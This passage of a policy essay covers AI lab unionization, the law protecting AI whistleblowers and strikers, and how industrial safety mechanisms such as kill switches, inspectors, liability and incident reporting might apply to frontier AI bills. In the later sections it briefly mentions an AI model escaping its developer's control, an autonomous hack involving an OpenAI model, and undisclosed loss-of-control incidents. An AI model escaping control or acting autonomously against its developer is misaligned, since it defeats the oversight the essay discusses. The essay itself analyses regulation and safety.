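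The campaign may already have helped to change one policy. Liguori published her employment agreement, which barred her from saying anything negative about DeepMind for the rest of her life. Steinhorn says the company is now looking to amend these clauses.

Another union, Prospect, has started more cautiously. Since the end of October 2026, British unions have had a legal right to enter workplaces to recruit, and employers that keep refusing can be fined up to £500,000. In November, Google agreed to let Prospect speak to its more than 7,000 British staff, as Stan (2026) reported in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*. Prospect wants a say over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI. These demands are closer to what unions have won in other industries than to those of the DeepMind campaign.

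### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust." The Associated Press reported both the company's account and the researchers' in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the three had broken its policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

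The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to Korbak, the company objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, even though talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's messages about the firings had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

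Nobody outside the company can judge these accounts without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. A union contract would probably have provided a way to find out. Such contracts usually require the employer to show good cause for a dismissal and let the union take the case to an arbitrator, the process Politico's journalists used in a dispute over AI tools. Most American workers without a union contract are employed "at will," meaning the employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not specifically forbid.

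### What the law protects

Labor law mainly protects workers who take action over their own working conditions. In both the United States and Britain, an AI researcher who stops work because a model might hurt strangers has much less protection.

The US National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection," such as the machinists who walked out of a freezing workshop. But in *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), the National Labor Relations Board ruled that the Act did not protect nursing home employees who had called a state hotline about excessive heat, because they were acting for the residents rather than themselves. Staff who walked out over a dangerous AI model could lose for the same reason. They would have a stronger case if they were also protesting how the company treated employees who reported dangers.

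American employers do not have to bargain over every business decision. In *First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB* (1981), the Supreme Court gave product type and design as examples of decisions that affect employment only indirectly. The National Labor Relations Board now has a Republican majority and enough members to decide cases again, and it may reconsider several of its precedents, according to OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia*.

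Whistleblower laws fit the problem better because they cover danger to the public. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, reports that a complaint about OpenAI's restrictive secrecy agreements influenced several whistleblower measures, including a federal bill introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley and California's SB 53. SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting that a catastrophic risk poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public.

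SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. It covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem, but not reports to a private evaluator such as METR. The law also doesn't protect employees who refuse to keep working on a model they consider dangerous.

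Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 protects a wider group. Any worker may report a danger to the health or safety of "any individual" if the worker reasonably believes that the report is in the public interest. The rules are easiest to meet for reports to the employer or a regulator and much stricter for reports to the press. A contract cannot remove this right, so DeepMind's lifelong ban on criticism could not have stopped Liguori from making a protected report, though it could still have covered more general criticism.

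The same act gives British employees some protection when they refuse to put other people in danger. In *Masiak v. City Restaurants* (1999), a chef refused to cook chicken he thought was unfit to eat, and an appeal tribunal held that the law could cover danger to the public as well as to fellow workers. But the employee must reasonably believe the danger is serious and imminent, which would be hard to show for a model the company plans to release in six months.

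British law protects strikers only if the dispute is wholly or mainly about employment matters such as pay, conditions or the allocation of work. In *BBC v. Hearn* (1977), a union threatened to stop the BBC from broadcasting a football final to apartheid South Africa, and the Court of Appeal ruled that this was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that it might have been one if the union had asked for a contract term letting its members refuse such work. A judge in a later House of Lords case thought a union could not turn an unrelated dispute into a trade dispute just by demanding a new term.

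DeepMind's staff would therefore face less legal risk striking for a right of moral refusal, which concerns their own duties, than striking to make Google cancel a contract, though even a strike over moral refusal could end up in court.

### Would they use their power for safety?

The strongest display of power by AI staff so far did not help safety in any obvious way. After OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman was back within five days. Bayesian Investor's *Should You Honor an AI's Picket Line?* (2026) cites the episode as evidence that staff can influence management. But the staff used that influence to defeat a nonprofit board whose job was to put OpenAI's mission ahead of its profits.

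They had a financial reason to do so, since the crisis had put a planned sale of employees' shares in doubt. Suppose a researcher earns $500,000 a year and owns $3 million of the company's shares. If delaying a new model lowers the share price by 10 percent, the researcher loses $300,000, or about seven months' pay. Coal miners who struck over dust lost wages, but they had no shares in the mine that could lose value.

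Employees' shares matter less in the DeepMind dispute because Alphabet is so large that losing one military contract would barely affect its share price. They would matter much more if staff at a company that sells little besides AI wanted to delay its main product. Wealth can also make protest easier, because a researcher with savings can afford to lose a job.

Some critics suspect that employees care less about AI safety than their managers do, although they base this on conversations with a few people. Others point out that workers campaign more often against dangers to themselves than against dangers to the public. The finding that plants treated and recycled less of their toxic waste after a union won gives this worry some support. Miners wanted safer mines partly because they were dying in them, but AI researchers have no comparable personal interest in stopping a drone strike or a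 cyberattack on strangers.

*Unions for AI safety*, an early forum proposal, raised the related doubt that well-paid AI workers might not think they need a union. It added that their pay would let them fund one generously. The DeepMind drive has since shown that some well-paid researchers will join a union for the sake of people outside the company.

Employees may still disagree about which dangers matter. The DeepMind campaign is about who uses the technology, and a company could give up every military contract and still release a model that it cannot control. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that American staff worry more about AI's threat to human existence, and thought this might start a union movement in the United States too. A union would have to follow its majority, which might want higher pay. Companies might also respond by hiring fewer people who seem likely to object to their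 work.

### Organizing across companies

Staff who block a contract or delay a model at one company may just move the business to a rival whose employees object less. In April, Google's spokeswoman described the company as part of "a broad consortium of leading AI labs" and other technology companies serving national security, so the Pentagon has several suppliers to choose from.

Employees have tried to solve this by acting together. In February 2026, Anthropic was refusing the Defense Department's demand for unrestricted use of its AI. Two coalitions that included employees of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI asked their own companies to refuse too, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026). One joint statement, *Major worker organizations unite against dangerous AI demands* (Amazon Employees for Climate Justice), also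 asked for transparency about contracts with immigration agencies and a federal law against using AI for violence and mass surveillance.

The Trump administration labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk," and Anthropic sued. More than 30 Google and OpenAI employees, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a legal brief supporting Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). It was unusual for employees to support a competitor in court, but Google kept its own military work.

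In July, staff from several leading AI companies wrote in a letter that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress," according to Fortune (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. A limit on every company would not put any one of them behind its rivals. But the signers did not threaten to stop work, and a company can ignore a letter more easily than a strike.

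A union with members at several companies could make such a threat. The DeepMind organizers hope that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic will copy their methods in Britain, and one organizer told Steinhorn that some Anthropic employees are becoming interested.

American antitrust law has exempted ordinary union activity since 1914, and AI safety employees want limits on projects more than higher pay. These are the main answers to a commenter on *What if AI safety employees unionised*, a 2026 forum discussion, who objected that suppliers should not collude to fix prices, whether they sell goods or labor. But in *Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3* (1945), the Supreme Court ruled that a union lost the exemption by joining with employers to keep competing products out of New York. If a union persuaded several AI companies to agree to delay their models, a court might treat this as an illegal agreement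 between competitors.

### What happens when AI does the research?

A coal strike stopped production at once. If AI researchers went on strike, the models already in use would keep running, and most of the harm to the company would come later, when its next model was late. Liguori told Steinhorn that AI companies "cannot afford strikes" because their systems need continuous maintenance, but that applies more to the engineers who keep the service running than to researchers. Google could also move some of London's work to its other offices. DeepMind staff have discussed "research strikes," but Liguori said they were not close to one.

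The researchers' power may also be temporary, because many of them are trying to automate their own work. Obsolete argues that if they succeed, they will be the first to lose their leverage, followed by everyone else. Tan and Redwine, the organizers whose book Doctorow reviewed, already see this happening across the tech industry. The introduction to their Jacobin interview, *Tech Workers' Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026), says tech workers' power has eroded recently, "especially because of AI." DeepMind employees told Steinhorn they want a union now, before companies can say that software could replace them too.

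Coal mining shows that automation doesn't always end workers' leverage. Machines had replaced most American coal miners by 1969, but the black lung strikers still shut down nearly all of West Virginia's mines that year because the machines needed operators. If AI systems can design experiments and train new models without human researchers, a strike by those researchers will stop very little of the work.

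Staff who are still hard to replace therefore have good reason to seek written terms now, since a contract can remain in force after they lose their bargaining power. In Britain, a collective agreement would also have to state in writing that it is legally binding, because the law otherwise presumes that it is not.

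## Which of the old safety mechanisms could work for AI?

Most of the mechanisms that made factories and mines safer could also protect workers whose jobs AI systems direct, because these workers face familiar dangers such as lifting heavy boxes too fast. The mechanisms are less suited to protecting customers and the public, and least suited to preventing catastrophes, such as an AI model escaping its developer's control or helping somebody make a biological weapon. Inspection is the main exception, because only a few companies build the most advanced models and their staff see the dangers first.

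| Mechanism | What made it work in industry | Workers managed by AI | Customers and the public | Catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required safeguard | A known fix that was easy to check | Good for limits on work pace | Good for known errors only | Poor, since few fixes are proven |
| Inspectors informed by workers | Insiders who saw the danger and could report it safely | Good | Fair | Good, if reliable tests exist |
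| Liability with insurance | Frequent accidents that the payer could prevent | Good for employees | Fair, if victims can prove the cause | Poor, since nobody could pay |
| Power to stop work | Danger that people on the spot could see | Good for sudden dangers | Fair | Fair, if a regulator has the power |
| Public inquiry | A visible disaster and power to compel evidence | Fair | Good | Poor, except after near misses |

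Nobody has tried most of these mechanisms on AI, so the ratings are judgments based on why each one worked or failed in industry.

Three proposals in the US Congress would apply several of the mechanisms to frontier models, the most advanced AI models. None had become law as of early December 2026. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and released the text as a discussion draft on December 2 (Targeted News Service). Senator Adam Schiff announced a second bill, the MONITOR Act, on December 3. The third, the FRONTIER Act, began in July as a bipartisan House bill. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised it, and her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the new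 version.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that three AI bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None of the bills would override stronger state laws.

### A required safeguard

The railroad coupler rule worked because a suitable coupler already existed and inspectors could easily check for it. American warehouse laws do not set a maximum work speed, but such a limit would also be easy to check. If it were 100 items an hour, an inspector could check the software's settings and the scanner records without following workers around.

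Some dangers to the public also have simple remedies. For example, a law could require hospital software to let a nurse override it. But such a rule deals only with the failure its drafters had in mind.

The closest proposal to the coupler rule for catastrophic harm is a "kill switch." A bill from Representative Ted Lieu would require AI companies to have one and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The switch resembles the removable plug that could have protected crane repairmen in Pittsburgh's steel mills.

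The repairman knew when he was in danger, but a company can shut down a model only if somebody notices the problem in time. It can also do so only on computers it controls, so the switch will not stop copies that a thief has taken or that the company has published for anyone to download.

Engineers have no proven fix for many other catastrophic dangers. Even the tests for finding them "don't exist yet," according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, which supports the FRONTIER Act. Legislators could instead impose a general duty, as Congress did in 1970 when it told employers to remove recognized hazards. In September, senators were discussing a similar duty for AI companies, according to Rozen (2026), *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*.

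But a general duty would do little about dangers nobody has recognized. Courts might also judge a company's precautions by what its competitors do, as Pennsylvania's judges once did. That would protect every developer if the whole industry was careless.

### Inspectors with informants inside

Warehouse workers could tip off inspectors, as British mill hands did, because they know which targets make them skip breaks. They often do not know how the software sets those targets, so an inspector would also need access to its data. A nurse can likewise see that a hospital's software has missed a sick patient. But no worker is watching when a chatbot gives dangerous advice to someone at home, so there may be nobody to call an inspector.

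AI companies' employees are well placed to report catastrophic dangers. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* reports that all three protect whistleblowers. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, would also protect them, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

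In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups sent the Senate a letter asking for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits. They called whistleblower protections important but left them out of their minimum demands. The British experience suggests that those demands should include them. An auditor who relies on the company for information can miss what the company hides, just as Horner's deputy missed the children in the latrines at Earby.

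The proposals also differ over who should inspect. The SAFE AI draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would rely on independent private organizations. Either would be a large change, because safety claims about AI systems still rest on tests by the companies or by outsiders they select, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). The White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

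Supporters of private verifiers think competition will improve the tests. The idea goes back to 2023, when the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed that the government set the goals and licensed private regulators compete to meet them. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, verifiers would work hard because they could lose their licenses for biased or shoddy work. It adds that developers would avoid a verifier known for being slow.

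Letting a developer choose its verifier is also a concern, because the developer may avoid one whose thoroughness makes it slow. Parliament created a similar conflict of interest in 1856 when it let engineers arbitrate fencing disputes.

Government evaluators would not depend on AI companies for business, but there might be too few of them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, test every frontier model before release. Under that proposal, CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed a deadline. An understaffed CAISI could miss deadlines and so give the public little protection.

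The institute also notes that there are only about five frontier developers, so government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new private industry. This small number is the biggest advantage AI inspectors would have over factory inspectors. The Bangladesh Accord had 94 engineers for about 1,800 factories. The same number of evaluators would give each of five AI developers a team of about 19. The evaluators would still need reliable tests, because a model that passes a poor test could be as dangerous as an untested one.

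### Paying for the harm

Workers' compensation worked best where accidents were common and employers could prevent them by changing a machine. *How factories were made safe* adds that insurers came to act somewhat like private inspectors. They saw accidents at many companies, so they could learn which safety methods worked and check whether their customers used them.

Workers' compensation already covers a warehouse employee who hurts his back, whether a foreman or a computer set the pace. But it charges the warehouse, and the company that wrote the software may pay nothing. It also leaves out many couriers who work through apps, because the law often does not treat them as employees.

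Customers and bystanders have no such system and usually have to sue. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports on a House draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to win damages from developers. The SAFE AI draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If a model broke into a business's computers, this could help the business, which would have trouble showing exactly which mistake in training caused the attack.

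Liability gives a company much too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, because the company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs the world $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the developer's expected loss is at most $500 million. The developer would therefore have no financial reason to spend $2 billion a year on a safeguard that removed the danger, even though the safeguard would cost far less than the harm it was expected to prevent.

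Insurance does not solve this, since insurers can also run out of money and have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on. The United States handles a similar problem by making nuclear plant owners buy private insurance up to a limit and share the cost of larger accidents up to a second limit. AI companies could form a similar pool. But each company would then pay only part of the cost of its own accidents, which was the main weakness of Germany's early accident insurance.

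Fines for breaking safety rules avoid part of the problem because the government can impose them before anyone gets hurt. The July version of the FRONTIER Act allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), so a single violation lasting 30 days could cost up to $30 million. IAPP reports that the three state laws cap the total at between $1 million and $3 million, so a large developer could treat the fine as a minor expense, as many mill owners did.

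### Stopping the work

A Swedish safety representative can stop a job because the danger is immediate, people at the workplace can see it, and an inspector soon decides who is right. This power fits a warehouse robot with a broken sensor better than it fits a fast work pace, because a back injury can take months to develop. Ontario's right to refuse is more useful against a fast pace because it also covers slower dangers.

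Strangers an AI system might hurt are usually not present to stop it. A hospital or bank could give the employee who supervises the system the power to stop it, with the same protection from punishment that a safety representative has.

A single AI researcher who refused to train a dangerous model would probably not stop the project, because the company could give the job to someone else. A rule like Ontario's, which requires that the replacement be told about the refusal, would at least pass on the warning, but only a regulator could reliably stop the work.

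The SAFE AI draft would let the commerce secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. It would also let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep humans involved in the research. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. But they think the draft's biggest problem is that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

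The MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This resembles the licensing that British miners asked for in 1847, and the Home Secretary's objection to their plan applies here too, because a developer could blame the regulator after a disaster. A licensing law would therefore need to keep the developer liable even after approval.

Approval before release also comes too late for some dangers, such as a model escaping while the company is still using it internally.

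### Learning from near misses

New York's Factory Investigating Commission followed a disaster that the public could not ignore, and it had the power to make witnesses testify under oath. An inquiry into a fatal crash by a driverless truck could work the same way, provided the company had to keep the vehicle's data. Warehouse injuries happen one at a time and rarely make the news, so a systematic count like Eastman's is a better model for them.

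The worst AI catastrophe might leave nobody to hold an inquiry. Even a smaller one could be unprecedented, so there may be no record of similar accidents to learn from. The best way to address this is to investigate near misses. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that Lieu's kill switch bill followed an autonomous hack involving an OpenAI model. The July FRONTIER Act would have required developers to report critical safety incidents, and large developers to also report catastrophic risks from models they were using only internally.

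Compulsory reporting matters because companies have reasons to keep near misses quiet. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its partners complained that AI companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. But near misses may not influence legislators for long. Fishback found that even mine explosions with many deaths did little to change American state laws.

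### Steamboats and food

Mill hands and miners saw each other every day and could stop work together. Most people whom AI might harm will never meet, and they can't strike because they don't work for an AI company. Steamboat passengers and buyers of food and medicine had the same problem. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026) examines the laws Congress passed to protect them and draws lessons for AI.

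In April 1838 the boilers of the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. Congress passed a safety act that July, but it did not define a safe boiler or an adequate number of lifeboats. Federal judges, who knew little about steamboats, had to appoint the inspectors, and many people who did know about steamboats had money in the business. Standards varied from one district to the next.

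In July 1852 the steamboat *Henry Clay*, with about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, was wrecked while racing a rival down the Hudson, and at least 70 people died. Congress passed a stricter act 33 days later, which specified boiler materials and pressure tests and required licenses for pilots and engineers. But the act left inspection to local officials and did not ban racing. In 1865 a badly repaired boiler blew up on the overloaded *Sultana* and killed an estimated 1,700 people. In 1871 Congress created a national inspection service that could write safety rules, investigate accidents and limit the number of passengers.

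This history explains why Congress kept changing the law. It is weaker evidence of how many lives each act saved, because Lindsey relies on famous wrecks instead of death rates per passenger.

One of the food and drug laws of 1906 required accurate labels on medicines but did not make manufacturers prove that a medicine was safe or effective. The government had to find a dangerous product on sale and then prove the danger. This weakness is the main argument for requiring approval first, as the MONITOR Act would.

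The other law put federal inspectors in meatpacking plants, much as the SAFE AI draft would put evaluators in AI companies. The largest packers opposed it until they saw that inspection could win back their customers. They then supported it on terms that suited them, with taxpayers covering the cost. Lindsey warns that inspectors who work so closely with an industry may start to favor it.

Lindsey uses these cases to criticize SB 1047, a California AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. One forecast put the cost of that much computing at about $155 million in 2024 but only $31 million by 2029, so the bill would soon have excluded many of the models it was written for. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing threshold but not lowered the cost threshold.

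Lindsey concludes that AI law should be specific, rely on a central expert body and adapt as the technology changes. It should also cover how people use AI, since the early steamboat laws regulated boilers but not racing. But a specific law is hard to keep up to date unless the expert body can rewrite the details without a new act, as the steamboat inspectors could from 1871.

### The case against copying industrial safety law

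Lindsey also gives the critics' best historical example, Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865. The act required every self-propelled road vehicle to have a crew of three, one of whom walked at least sixty yards ahead with a red flag. The speed limit was four miles an hour, or two in towns. Parliament was thinking of steam engines that weighed up to fourteen tons, and horse-carriage operators and railway companies had lobbied for limits on their new competitor. The same rules applied to much lighter cars until 1896.

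Critics of SB 1047 feared a similar result. More than 140 startups called its computing threshold arbitrary in a joint letter. Others warned that small companies, unlike large ones, could not afford the paperwork, and that developers would stop sharing their models for fear of lawsuits. The AI researcher Andrew Ng argued that the law should target people who misuse AI instead of those who develop it. A rule that delays a useful medical system could also lead to deaths, although nobody would record them as accidents.

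Detailed rules can also distract companies from safety. Aldrich thought Europe's strict machine-guarding laws had made employers focus on compliance, while American employers, once they had to pay for injuries, looked for cheaper ways to prevent them.

Some of these costs are avoidable. The July FRONTIER Act would have spared startups by requiring independent verification only of very large developers. But an exemption for small developers may let a dangerous model through. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, took only about 3 percent of SB 1047's computing threshold to train, yet it outscored frontier models from a few months earlier on one test of general ability.

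Large companies may also weaken the rules, as the meatpackers did. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) reports that Anthropic circulated a draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argues that the draft could have made a dangerous release harder to stop than it already was. This is a reason to distrust company drafts, but it does not show that the public would be safer with no law.

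The critics' case is weakest against rules on AI in the workplace, because a limit on warehouse quotas would hardly slow AI research. It is stronger against requiring approval for frontier models, where a long delay could help a foreign competitor that does not have to wait. American states likewise feared that factories would move to places with weaker laws. A federal law reduced that fear, but there is no world government to pass a similar law for AI.

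A country can still require foreign companies to meet its rules if they want to sell there. The clothing brands in the Bangladesh Accord similarly used their buying power across borders. But a model that anyone can download may cause harm in a country where its developer sells nothing.

Limiting every country at once would require an agreement and a way to check that each country was keeping it. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed the July letter asking the US government to support work on tools for such checks, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill written in response, would have CAISI track how far AI systems can develop their own successors. This would help the United States watch for the danger, but other countries would need to allow similar monitoring before anyone could enforce a shared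 limit.
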